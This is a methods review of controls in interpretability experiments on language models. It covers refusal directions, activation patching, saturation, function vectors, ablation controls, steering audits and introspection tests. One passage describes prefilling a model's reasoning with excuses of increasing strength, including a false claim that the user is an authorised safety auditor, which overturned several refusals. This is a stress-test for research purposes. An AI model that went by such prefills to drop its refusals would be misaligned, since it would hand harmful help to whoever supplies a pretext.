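Participation ratios are also sensitive to sample size. Chun and colleagues show that the usual estimate is too low when there are few texts or few recorded dimensions. With *P* texts and *Q* dimensions, it follows approximately

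$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

The ratios for OLMo come from 240 texts. Correcting for the bias from this sample size raises the decision token's ratio from 14.7 to about 15.7 and the content average from 40.4 to about 49, so the bias can't explain the gap between them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) adds that noise can bias the ratio upward, because noise spread evenly over all dimensions makes the activations look less concentrated than they are.

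A low ratio is a warning sign, but a control is a more direct test. Reblitz-Richardson marked any position with a ratio below 30 as unsuitable for the projection test. By that rule, Llama's content average (26.7) and GPT-OSS's decision token (9.4, or 12.8 after dividing each dimension by its standard deviation) would both fail. Yet the moral directions at the GPT-OSS token scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, just enough to pass.

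The control did fail on GPT-OSS at another position, midway through the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Its moral directions scored 0.57 there, against a null of 0.64. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of OLMo that also reasons before answering, scored 0.22 against 0.40 at the same stage. The control passed on both models at the instruction token, earlier in the same runs. A researcher therefore has to run the control at each position, because a pass at one position is weak evidence that it will pass at another.

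The null can also be unreliable when one dimension holds much of the variance, as in Qwen (59%) and Llama (32%). Random directions matched to such a covariance nearly all point along the dominant dimension, so their scores depend mostly on whether that dimension lies in the subspace. Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy was to divide every dimension by its standard deviation. This did not change the verdict on OLMo, which has no dominant dimension. But on one test of Qwen, it put the refusal direction above the controls, while removing the dominant dimensions put it below them. Both repairs are reasonable, so neither result is a sound basis for a conclusion when they disagree.

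### A different measurement at the same token

One can still compare two single directions at the decision token. Reblitz-Richardson computed a judgement direction there from the difference between activations that precede approving and disapproving judgements. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Model | Size of the cosine | 95th percentile of random pairs |
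|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |

In about 15 dimensions, random pairs of directions overlap noticeably, but two estimates of the same direction would still score far higher. Reblitz-Richardson estimated OLMo's refusal direction from separate halves of the prompts, and the estimates had a reliability of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. This works as a positive control, although the paper presents it only as a check on noise. The cosine test can detect a match at a position where the projection test can't detect moral content.

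The result rules out a close match between refusal and judgement in OLMo and Llama. Reblitz-Richardson describes it as active separation, with no detectable coupling above a cosine of 0.10. But the study's threshold for detecting a coupling is the null's 95th percentile plus 0.05, which is 0.46 for OLMo, so a cosine of 0.3 would also have counted as a null result. And if the null is roughly normal, about a third of unrelated pairs would score below 0.10, so the low value is not evidence of active separation. The Qwen result is weaker because it depends on how the activations are scaled.

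Perpendicular directions can also affect each other through later layers. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgement direction from OLMo's layer 16, the model refused 12 of 100 harmful requests that it had previously answered. Removing any of five random directions changed none.

### Checking a patch with a second outcome

To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The runs use matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. The experiment measures how far the patch moves the model along its refusal direction at the decision token.

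On OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson limited the patch to between 1 and 16 moral directions and measured what share of the full patch's effect remained. A second outcome, movement along the judgement direction, showed whether these patches carried any moral content.

| Moral directions in the patch | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
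| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The effect on judgement kept growing beyond three directions, so the additional directions probably carried something useful, which the refusal column alone doesn't show. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal responds to a narrow signal of harm and ignores most other moral content. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the refusal results come from only 42 pairs. In a related comparison, the gap between the two outcomes was 0.21 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.39), and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving it would take about 140 pairs.

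The second outcome, judgement, was even more useful on Llama, where patching at first seemed not to work. Its effect on refusal varied in sign from pair to pair, with a median of only 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.31. A software error or badly matched requests could have produced this scatter, but neither was likely, because the same patch shifted judgement consistently, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

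Such a check can rule out errors only in the steps that the two outcomes share. A mistake in the refusal direction, for example, would not affect the judgement result. The second outcome also has to be one that the patch should change, or a failure there would be as ambiguous as the first one.

Reblitz-Richardson considered rerunning the Llama experiment with more pairs but calculated that no feasible number of pairs would help. The analysis divided the effect of a limited patch by the effect of the full one, and on Llama the full effect was close to zero. For example, if the limited patch has an effect of 0.02, the ratio is 4 when the full effect is 0.005 and −4 when it is −0.005. Nadaf found the same problem in simulations for the study of emergent misalignment and reported that when the denominator's confidence interval includes zero, the ratio takes extreme values so often that the estimate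 is uninformative.

### Saturation

Reblitz-Richardson's first explanation for Llama's erratic refusal results was saturation, meaning that an outcome is already at its maximum or minimum, so a manipulation can't move it further. Llama refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful requests without a patch, which left little room for an increase.

Saturation can hide movement away from the limit as well. Suppose a model has an internal refusal score *s* and refuses with probability

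$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

At a score of 6, the model refuses 99.8% of the time. A manipulation that lowers the score by 2 reduces the rate to 98.2%, so the model would still refuse all of seven requests in a row 88% of the time. If the score started at 0, the same manipulation would cut the rate from 50% to 12%.

Something like this may have happened on GPT-OSS-20B. Reblitz-Richardson prefilled the model's reasoning with an argument for or against answering. An inculpating prefill, which argued that a harmless request was dangerous, made the model refuse in 7 of 7 cases. An exculpating prefill, which argued that a harmful request was acceptable, flipped 0 of 7 refusals. Taken at face value, these results mean that argument could push the model only towards refusing.

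The analysis also made this result look more precise than it was. Its bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, gave a confidence interval of zero width because all seven results were failures. A prefill that works 35% of the time would still fail seven times in a row about 5% of the time. The two sets of requests also had different starting refusal rates, which could rise on the harmless requests but were already at the maximum on the harmful ones.

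The usual remedy is to pick borderline requests that the model refuses about half the time. GPT-OSS had almost none, with only 5.6% of the harmful requests having a refusal rate anywhere near half. Reblitz-Richardson instead wrote a series of prefills that excuse the request with increasing strength. In one strong version, the prefilled analysis claims that the user is an authorised safety auditor. At the highest strength, the prefills flipped 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat test on the same requests.

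The model normally refused these requests too, so saturation had made a flip require a stronger argument but had not made it impossible. With ten requests, the 95% interval for the flip rate is about 31% to 83%. That is enough to reject the idea that the model's refusals never yield to argument, but the interval is too wide to establish how often they do.

Reblitz-Richardson also measured the position of the decision token's activation along the refusal direction, a continuous readout that could have registered movement too small to change the answer. The activation moved steadily towards compliance as the prefills grew stronger, which seemed to support the behavioural result. Reblitz-Richardson later found that the activation moved at least as far along about one in five of 500 random directions matched to the activations' covariance. The prefill changes the activation along many directions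 at once, so the readout was not specific to refusal, and only the changed answers remain as evidence.

A similar comparison overturned a result on Llama. Adding the harm direction to the residual stream had seemed to flip 23% of the model's replies from one judgement to the other, but when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test alongside random directions of the same length, the harm direction flipped none. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same principle to an image model by testing how much effect any change of the same size would have at the same place.

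### Measuring after the model has committed

Saturation did not fully explain Llama's erratic refusals. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the patching at layer 16 with 36 pairs of requests that Llama refused about half the time, so refusal could rise or fall. Adding harmful content raised the refusal measure by 0.142, but removing it changed the measure by only −0.014 (95% interval −0.084 to 0.052).

The study summarises such differences as an asymmetry:

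$$A = \frac{|\text{effect of adding}| - |\text{effect of removing}|}{|\text{effect of adding}| + |\text{effect of removing}|}$$

For Llama at layer 16, *A* was +0.82, so adding harmful content had about ten times the effect of removing it. Harmless content seemed unable to undo Llama's refusal once harmful content had triggered it. OLMo's value at the same layer was −0.20.

Reblitz-Richardson then removed harmful content at several layers of Llama.

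| Layer patched | Change in refusal when harmful content is removed |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.12 |
| 12 | −0.11 |
| 14 | −0.20 |
| 16 | −0.014 |

The effect is clear up to layer 14 and gone by layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that Llama's refusal is already determined by then, so removing the harmful content comes too late to change it. Sampling temperature has the reverse problem, because it acts after the stage that a pipeline measures. Here the outcome was measured late enough, but the patch acted after the model had already used the content.

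At layer 12, Llama's asymmetry was −0.28 and OLMo's was −0.54, so the difference between the models fell from 1.03 at layer 16 to 0.26. Llama's 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.03, so it may have no asymmetry at that layer. The study gives no interval for the remaining difference. Layer 12 was also only one of the layers where removal works on Llama, and a full rerun of the tests there gave a removal effect of −0.57, five times the figure in the table. The evidence no longer supports the latch, but the size of the effect that replaced it is uncertain.

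Independent work on other tasks shows that results can depend heavily on the layer tested. *Claim Laundering* (2026) studies models that make decisions for AI agents from direct observations and written records. In a model with 32 layers, patches at the decision position had no effect before layer 16. At layer 24, patching restored 60% to 72% of an observation's influence on the decision, but only 21% to 25% of a written claim's. The claim's influence arrives mostly in the last layers, so a researcher who tested only layer 24 would have underestimated it.

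*Claim Laundering* also reports a manipulation applied too late in the model. Removing the record's own tokens from the last layers left the decision unchanged because the information had already spread to later tokens. Without the tests at other depths, this result would have looked like evidence that the model did not use the record.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) looked for the depth at which refusal recovers in models that had lost it through fine-tuning. The original and damaged models ran on identical tokens, and at every step the damaged model's entire activation at one layer was replaced with the original's. Recovery jumped at a certain depth instead of rising gradually. Patches beyond that depth worked, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's patches on Llama stopped working past a certain depth. The two results are compatible because an entire activation from a late layer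 already includes the decision, while a patch of the request's content must be applied early enough to influence it.

That study also reports every recovery relative to a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the damaged model's result without a patch, and the ceiling is its result when its last-layer activation is replaced with the original model's. The ceiling works as a positive control because a last-layer patch carries over nearly everything the original model has computed. If that patch failed to restore refusal, failures at earlier layers would give no evidence about where refusal arises.

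### How far the evidence extends

Each of the failures in Reblitz-Richardson's research programme appeared on only one or two of its four models. The control that scored below its null is best documented on OLMo, the misleading prefill result comes from GPT-OSS alone, and the depth problem comes from comparing Llama with OLMo. No outside group has replicated these failures. *Claim Laundering* and *Refusal Localizes* support the general point about depth but did not repeat the experiments.

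The programme also reports only the failures it caught, so nobody knows how many it missed. There is also no good estimate of how often the warning signs are false alarms. GPT-OSS's decision token is one false alarm, but four models are too few to give a rate. To estimate it, researchers would need to test many directions already known to be present at positions with a low participation ratio and count how often the rule rejects them.

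Reblitz-Richardson has published the analysis plans, with dated amendments, and the measurements behind the reported intervals. Other researchers can recheck the statistics without running the models, but would need new experiments to learn whether the same failures occur with other models and topics.

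## Controls for tests that alter the model's activations

A causal test changes an activation while the model runs and measures the effect on the output. It can show that the model uses the information in that activation, whereas a probe can show only that the information is present. The positive control for a causal test is therefore an intervention whose effect on the output is already known.

### Patching, ablation and function vectors

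*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, illustrates activation patching with three runs. The refusal experiments described earlier used the same method. In the first two runs, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift.

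If the answer doesn't change, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was somewhere else. That conclusion is justified only if the patch would have changed the answer had the information been there. The answer would also stay "Rome" if the software patched the wrong position.

Ablation removes something from a model's activations, usually by setting an activation to zero or subtracting one direction from it. This too can go wrong without an error message. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for GPT-2. Each attention layer has parallel units called heads, and a final step mixes their outputs. The code was meant to zero one head's output, but it zeroed a portion of the numbers after the mixing, when every head had already contributed to them. Across all 144 heads, the measured effects had almost no correlation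 (0.057) with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Huang now runs automatic checks that the software zeroes only the intended head.

Such checks confirm that the intervention happened, but a positive control also needs a known effect. Function vectors, which carry a task from one prompt to another, are a good candidate. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot, cold" and ends with a single word, a model can infer that it should give the opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted a vector for such tasks in four steps:

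1. Average each head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. Run the model on prompts whose example answers are shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrate it.
3. Replace one head's output with its average and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, then add up the averages of the heads with the largest effects.

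In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the vector came from the top ten heads. Adding it about a third of the way through the layers raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, with no examples in the prompt. In the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

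A method for detecting transferable tasks should be able to reproduce this result. The vector has to be inserted before the late layers, where its effect fell sharply.

### Moving a computation into another prompt

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether attention heads carry a computation that works in another prompt. The study used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five kinds of simple question, including arithmetic, comparisons and clock times. Quirke first looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on one kind of question more than on the others, then checked whether a probe could read the task from those heads.

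The clock-time questions in Qwen2.5-7B looked promising. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for any other kind of question. For the leading head, restoring its original output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the damage.

Quirke then copied that head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4. A control patch between prompts that asked for the same operation in different forms produced a larger rise, 1.338 nats, so the patch apparently carried general context from the source prompt rather than the operation. Without this control, the first result would have looked like a transfer of addition.

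None of the tested heads produced a clean transfer. Some patches had almost no effect, some moved the score the wrong way, and others had effects no larger than their controls. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

### Known states and the state Quirke sought

These failures could mean that the heads carry no transferable computation or that the method can't detect one. Quirke ran two positive controls to find out.

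The first used a function vector in Qwen, computed by averaging over prompts with examples. Quirke added it to a prompt that left the task open, a setting the paper calls the write regime. This raised the success rate on comparison questions from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector left the success rate at zero.

The second control was for the harder override regime, where the vector has to overcome an instruction already in the prompt. Quirke trained a two-layer model three times, from different random starts, to add and subtract numbers and keep the last digit. All three versions learned the task perfectly. Quirke then tested whether each version stored the requested operation in one compact place by swapping the residual stream at the instruction's position between prompts. Only one version showed a strong effect, with the swap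 transferring the operation 97% of the time.

In that version, adding the average difference between addition and subtraction prompts raised the override rate from 4% to 94%. The most effective random vector of the same length reached 33%. Quirke calls the other two versions inconclusive. They had no strong compact state for the method to find, so they do not count as failures of the method, and one success in three versions is not a detection rate.

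Both controls passed, but neither contained the kind of state Quirke was looking for.

| | Function-vector control | Small-model control | State sought in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Quirke altered | The residual stream | The residual stream | The outputs of attention heads |
| How | Added a vector | Added a vector | Replaced activations |
| Target prompt | Leaves the task open | Asks for the other operation | Asks for another operation |
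| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Two layers, trained for the task | Three general models |

Quirke concedes that neither control proves that the test can detect what attention heads carry when the prompt already specifies a task. The failed patches are therefore not evidence that such a state is absent. The two controls don't prove this together either. One used a real model and the other required an override, but neither did both or involved patching a head.

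The function vector's failure to override an explicit instruction makes the problem worse, because the vector was a real task state in one of the models under study. Perhaps no function vector is strong enough to override the prompt, in which case the failure doesn't show a flaw in the method. But then a head could carry a real task state and still fail Quirke's main test, which requires an override.

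Testing prompts that increasingly resist the intervention would help separate these possibilities. Todd and colleagues' shuffled prompts could be an intermediate step, since their examples are misleading but don't request a different task. On those prompts, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. The limit of Quirke's method would be clearer if it succeeded there and failed only against explicit instructions.

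Quirke also tried adding a direction for the inner operation in problems such as (*a* + *b*) × *c*. The run counted only if the chosen dose measurably changed the output without changing answers that should have stayed the same. Qwen gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials in each direction, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 10.9%. This is well below the 30% Quirke had set as the effect of interest.

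That limit applies to the intervention and leaves open whether a state exists. The dose barely affected the output in one of the two directions. The dose check shows that the vector had some effect, but no positive control showed that any vector at that layer could switch the operation.

### An ablation control with the wrong sign

In the sparse-autoencoder study described earlier, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, removing a feature supported its name for 45% of features, compared with 0.5% of matched comparison features. The positive control is used to estimate how many of the other 55% might have correct names that the removal test failed to support.

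The test scores each removal by the increase in prediction loss, Δ*L*, at positions where the next token is the named concept *C* and at all other positions:

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\text{other}}}{\text{standard error}}$$

A feature counts as supported if *S* is above 1.96 and the loss on the concept rises. For the control, the researchers replaced the feature with the gradient of the concept token's logit, the direction in which a small change raises that logit fastest. They expected ablating this direction to hurt predictions of the concept more than other predictions.

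The control covered two layers in each of two small Pythia models. In the table, "wrong sign" means the ablation hurt predictions of the concept less than it hurt other predictions. The middle column shows the remaining results.

| Model and layer | Detected | Right sign but below the threshold | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
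| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The 7% in the last row is low because the ablation did not produce the effect that the test is supposed to detect in 93% of those cases, so the negative results were correct. The test detected essentially all of the few cases with the right sign. It also supported 42% of the enriched features at that layer and only 2% of the comparison features, so a simple software error, such as a reversed sign, is unlikely.

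The paper does not explain why the ablation backfired, but the geometry suggests a reason. Let *g* be the gradient, *u* the vector of length 1 in the same direction, and *h* the activation. If ablation removes everything in *h* that lies along *u*, the concept's logit changes by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx -(h \cdot u)\,\lVert g \rVert$$

Removing the component of *h* along *u* lowers the logit as intended when *h* · *u* is positive, but raises it when *h* · *u* is negative, because the activation was already pointing away from the concept. If the gradient has length 0.5, removing a component of 2 lowers the logit by 1, and removing a component of −2 raises it by 1. The gradient gives the direction in which to push the activation, but not the sign of *h* · *u*.

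A more reliable control would subtract a fixed amount of *u* from every activation. If the amount is small enough, the logit falls whatever the activation was. This would test whether the pipeline can detect a drop in the concept's prediction, but it would no longer test removal.

The researchers used the control only where fewer than 10% of the ablations had the wrong sign, which excluded both layers of the larger model. They acknowledge that this rule is circular, because they use the same score *S* to judge whether the manipulation was valid and whether the test detected it. Suppose an ablation hurts the concept, but only by one standard error. Noise would then give the wrong sign about 16% of the time, and the test would detect the effect about 17% of the time. The rule would exclude that layer for an invalid manipulation, even though the problem was the noisy test. An effect of two standard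 errors would have the wrong sign only 2% of the time, so the rule would keep that layer. The rule therefore tends to keep layers where the test works well.

Noise can't explain the 93%, however, because symmetric noise would reverse a true effect with the right sign less than half the time. The manipulation clearly failed at layer 8 of the larger model. The 19% at layer 16 could come from noise, from a manipulation that fails for some concepts, or from both. Checking the sign on one set of texts and measuring detection on another would remove the part of the circularity that comes from shared noise.

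On the smaller model, where the control was valid, the test detected 90% of the gradient directions. It supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the comparison features. Because the test would miss few effects as strong as the gradient's, such misses can't explain most of the unsupported 60%. But the researchers chose the gradient for its strong effect on the concept, and a real feature may have a much weaker one. This control has the same limitation as Quirke's, because its target is easier to detect than the one in question.

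In a second intervention, the researchers activated each feature where it was normally inactive. This improved predictions of the concept for 100 of the 222 features that ablation had not supported, which suggests that some of them do have a causal role. Removing a feature may have little effect if other parts of the model can compensate, even when activating it has an effect. The activation test had no matched comparison features, so some of those 100 may be false positives. Of all the features tested, 30% were supported by neither intervention.

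The researchers fixed their analysis plan before the first run that used matched comparison features, but made seven changes after seeing the result. The gap between enriched and comparison features was similar before the changes (39 percentage points) and after them (45 percentage points). One change removed features whose concepts were too rare to test. Counting those features as unsupported would lower the 45% to 31%.

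### Showing that a strict test can be passed

A test can also fail to detect anything because its standard is too high. *SteerCheck* accepts a claim that adding a vector changes one particular behaviour only if the vector beats all three kinds of random direction described earlier, both on its average effect and on its effect near the bottom 5% of test items. For a fair comparison, it sets each direction's strength so that all of them disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

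In the main audit, a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic did not meet this standard. Its average effect exceeded those of the first two kinds of random direction but not the third, which comes from the same paired texts with signs flipped at random. On the weakest items, its effect exceeded none of the three. To check whether any vector could pass, the researchers tested one that makes a model continue an English text in French. It passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

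*SteerCheck* presents this control before the audit, but the researchers acknowledge that they ran it afterwards. They had fixed its design before seeing its results, so the order matters less than it would if they had searched for a vector that passed.

None of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis at Γ = 1.10. The paper doesn't define Γ, but in statistics the symbol usually limits how far the odds of a random assignment may depart from even. Under that convention, each pair's sign could have a probability anywhere between 47.6% and 52.4% instead of exactly 50%. The researchers call the analysis conservative, so the passes may still be real, but they depend on the signs being almost perfectly random.

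The control was also easier to pass than the audit. It had more statistical power because it used 512 test items, while the audit used 128, and making a model write French is a much more obvious change than making it less sycophantic. The passes show that the standard can be met, but not that the smaller audit could have detected a real effect on sycophancy.

A separate calibration comes closer to answering that question. The researchers built vectors at known angles to the gradient of the sycophancy score and checked which ones had an average effect above the 95th percentile of every kind of random direction. Vectors passed at a cosine of 0.20 to the gradient but not at 0.15. The audited vector's cosine was 0.154, so it was close to the limit of what the comparison could detect. The calibration did not cover the requirement for the weakest items, so the sensitivity of that part of the test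 is unknown.

Most of the difficulty comes from the sign-flipped directions. About a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the audited vector, and the four out of 320 that exceeded its average effect all had cosines above 0.80. Because those four were nearly copies of the vector, their results are weak evidence that its effect is unspecific. If the comparison directions had been drawn evenly from all dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 to 0.07 with the gradient would have been enough to pass, even under the audit's stricter threshold.

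## A model trained to report the change it must detect

A researcher can alter an activation and ask the model whether anything has changed, instead of measuring the effect on its output. If the model answers "no", the alteration may have left no trace, the model may be unable to report it, or the software may have misread the answer. To separate these possibilities, *OWMI* (Open-Weight Masked Introspection; Ferrara, 2026) used two positive controls, including a model trained to report this kind of change. The work is a preprint from August 2026 and is still under review.

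### Asking a model whether anything changed

Ferrara tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. In the main comparison, he gave each model a benchmark question, altered its residual stream at layer 16, and asked whether its computation had changed before it had answered the question. The model had to reply in a fixed format and state its confidence.

Each altered run had three comparisons:

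- a sham run with the same question and no alteration, which exposes models that claim a change whatever happens;
- a run with a random perturbation at the same place, which shows whether the model notices the particular change or just any disturbance;
- a text-only observer, an unaltered copy of the model that judges from the visible text. In the main comparison, it saw only the prompt, because there was no answer yet.

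In total, there were more than 78,000 measurements. Most of the results come from three experiments.

| Experiment | Models | Usable pairs of altered and sham runs | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 8 | 508 | Model and benchmark |
| Strength | 2 | 11,216 | Strength of the alteration |
| Breadth | 3 | 1,113 | Depth and target, including attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features |

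### Scoring a yes-or-no report

Let *H* be the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and *F* the share of sham runs in which it does. One measure of how well the reports separate the two is d-prime:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If a model reports a change in 84% of altered runs and 50% of sham runs, d-prime is about 1.

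The other measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H - F}{2}$$

A model that always answers "yes" detects every alteration, but *H* and *F* are both 1, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. Its d-prime is 0. (Φ⁻¹ is infinite at 1, so Ferrara replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of runs, and a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*).)

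Some models hardly vary their answers. In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change in either altered or sham runs. Mistral-7B would look excellent on detection rate alone, since it reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs, but it also reported one in 89.5% of sham runs.

D-prime can mislead when a model rarely reports a change. Gemma-2-9B had the highest d-prime of the eight models, 0.53, but an AUROC of only 0.511. Two reports of a change in 88 altered runs and none in 88 sham runs would give both figures.

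### The null result and the equivalence test

In the strength experiment, the pooled AUROC was about 0.5007. The models made 1.4 more reports of a change per thousand altered runs than per thousand sham runs, or about 16 more reports over the whole experiment.

A non-significant result would not have shown that the effect is this small. Suppose a small study finds an AUROC of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.05. The difference from 0.5 isn't significant, but a true value of 0.59 would also fit the data. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is at least as large as some margin δ, and asks whether the data rule this out in both directions. When the estimate is above chance, the smallest margin that they rule out at the 5% level is

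$$\delta = (\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5) + 1.64 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error. For the small study, δ is 9.2 percentage points, so the study says very little. Ferrara's data rule out an advantage of 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level and one of 0.15 points at *p* < 0.0001.

The same result would have been significant under a conventional test, since the 95% interval for d-prime (0.0017 to 0.0062) excludes zero. The equivalence test is more informative here because, with thousands of pairs, an effect can be distinguishable from zero and still be far too small to use.

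The 0.15-point bound applies to only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, because the strength experiment covered no others. Two-thirds of its pairs came from Qwen, which almost always gives the same answer, and this low variation helps make the bound so tight. The other six models contributed only 10 to 88 pairs each to the main comparison. Their results are consistent with chance, but there are too few pairs to support a similar bound.

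The bound also leaves out uncertainty about scoring. Ferrara dropped a pair if the software couldn't read one of its answers. Counting unreadable answers as no evidence of a change moved d-prime from 0.0039 to −0.122, because altered runs produced more of them. The shift doesn't support introspection, since it is in the wrong direction, but it is about 32 times the size of the original estimate, so that small positive estimate is not meaningful by itself.

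### A probe and a trained model

To test whether the alteration left a trace, Ferrara trained linear probes on activations from the two models in the strength experiment. At layer 16, where the alteration takes place, the probe classified 95.8% of test runs correctly in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. Guessing would score 50%. The probes made no errors at layers 20 and 24 in either model, or at layer 31 in Mistral. Each test set had only 48 runs, so a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%.

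The other control tested the reporting and scoring. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered runs and 400 sham runs to report whether a change had taken place. In each altered run, a random vector replaced the activations at the first three tokens. He then tested the model on 100 new vectors, and it reported a change in all 100 altered runs and in none of 100 sham runs. The resulting d-prime of 5.15 is the highest possible with 100 runs per condition, because the correction changes rates of 100% and 0% to 99.5% and 0.5%.

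| Stage | Linear probe | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| The alteration leaves a trace in the activations | Tested | Tested, in a model with changed weights |
| The model turns the trace into a verdict | Not tested | Added or strengthened by training |
| The software reads and scores the verdict | Not tested | Tested |

Both controls passed while the ordinary model failed, so Ferrara places the failure at the middle stage, between the internal state and the verbal report. Locating it took both controls, because the probe alone would not have ruled out a fault in the scoring software, and the trained model alone would not have shown that the alteration left a usable trace in the ordinary model.

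This argument is strongest for Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with both controls. Mistral had only the probe, and the other six had neither.

Even for Qwen, the probe result doesn't show whether information about the alteration reached the last token, where the model begins its report. The probe used activations averaged over all positions in the prompt, including the altered ones, so it could detect the alteration even if attention never carried that information to the last token. A probe trained on the last token alone would test this.

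In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector at one of ten positions in the prompt. They then clustered the last token's activations and checked whether the clusters matched the altered positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the match improved sharply at layer 17. Information about an alteration can therefore reach the last token, where the report starts, at least for vectors chosen to be easy for the model to locate.

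### A control with a faulty pass criterion

To find out how well a probe could score by luck, Ferrara shuffled the labels and retrained each probe 200 times. His software was set to pass this control only if every retrained probe scored within 10 percentage points of chance, and the control failed.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real probe's margin over chance | 45.8 points | 25.0 points |
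| Largest shuffled margin, 5 refits | 12.5 points | 10.4 points |
| Largest shuffled margin, 200 refits | 22.9 points | 20.8 points |

The criterion was flawed because the largest of many random results grows with the number of draws. The shuffled margins had a standard deviation of about 7 points. If they are roughly normal, a sound probe would fail the check about 60% of the time with five refits and almost always with 200. More refits should make the check more reliable because they give a better estimate of the null distribution, but under this criterion they make it harder to pass.

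Ferrara reported the failure, left the failing flag in the released files, and compared the real margins with the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, which was 12.5 points for both models. Both real margins were well above it.

Replacing a criterion after it has failed carries the same risk as redesigning a failed control. But the flaw in this criterion doesn't depend on the result, and both real margins exceeded every shuffled one. Mistral's margin was only narrowly above the highest shuffled margin, at 25.0 points against 20.8, a difference of two runs on a 48-run test.

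### What the trained model can't show

A model that is always right and always uses the required format is easy for the software to score, so its success doesn't show that the pipeline would also detect a weak or differently worded report.

The software always picked the model's top-ranked token, so scoring the verdict alone would miss some weak reports. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 1% in sham runs and 40% in altered runs. The model would output "no" every time, a form of saturation, and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 however many runs there were. Comparing the logits of "yes" and "no" would reveal the difference.

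A model that reports the change less reliably would be a better test. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), the study whose method Ferrara adapted, trained seven models to detect concept vectors. The fine-tuning adds a separate set of weight changes, which a researcher can scale down. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was 95% with the changes at full strength, 77% at 0.7 strength, and 43% at half strength. Running models scaled to different strengths through a pipeline would produce a dose curve for the report, much as planted signals do for activations.

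The control is also specific to the kind of change in the training data. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested their Gemma model on vectors computed in other ways. It detected vectors with a cosine of about 0.7 or more to the training kind at rates of 64% to 96%, and those with a cosine below 0.3 at rates of at most 9%. It detected no random directions, but the training had included random vectors as examples of no concept, so this failure was partly learned.

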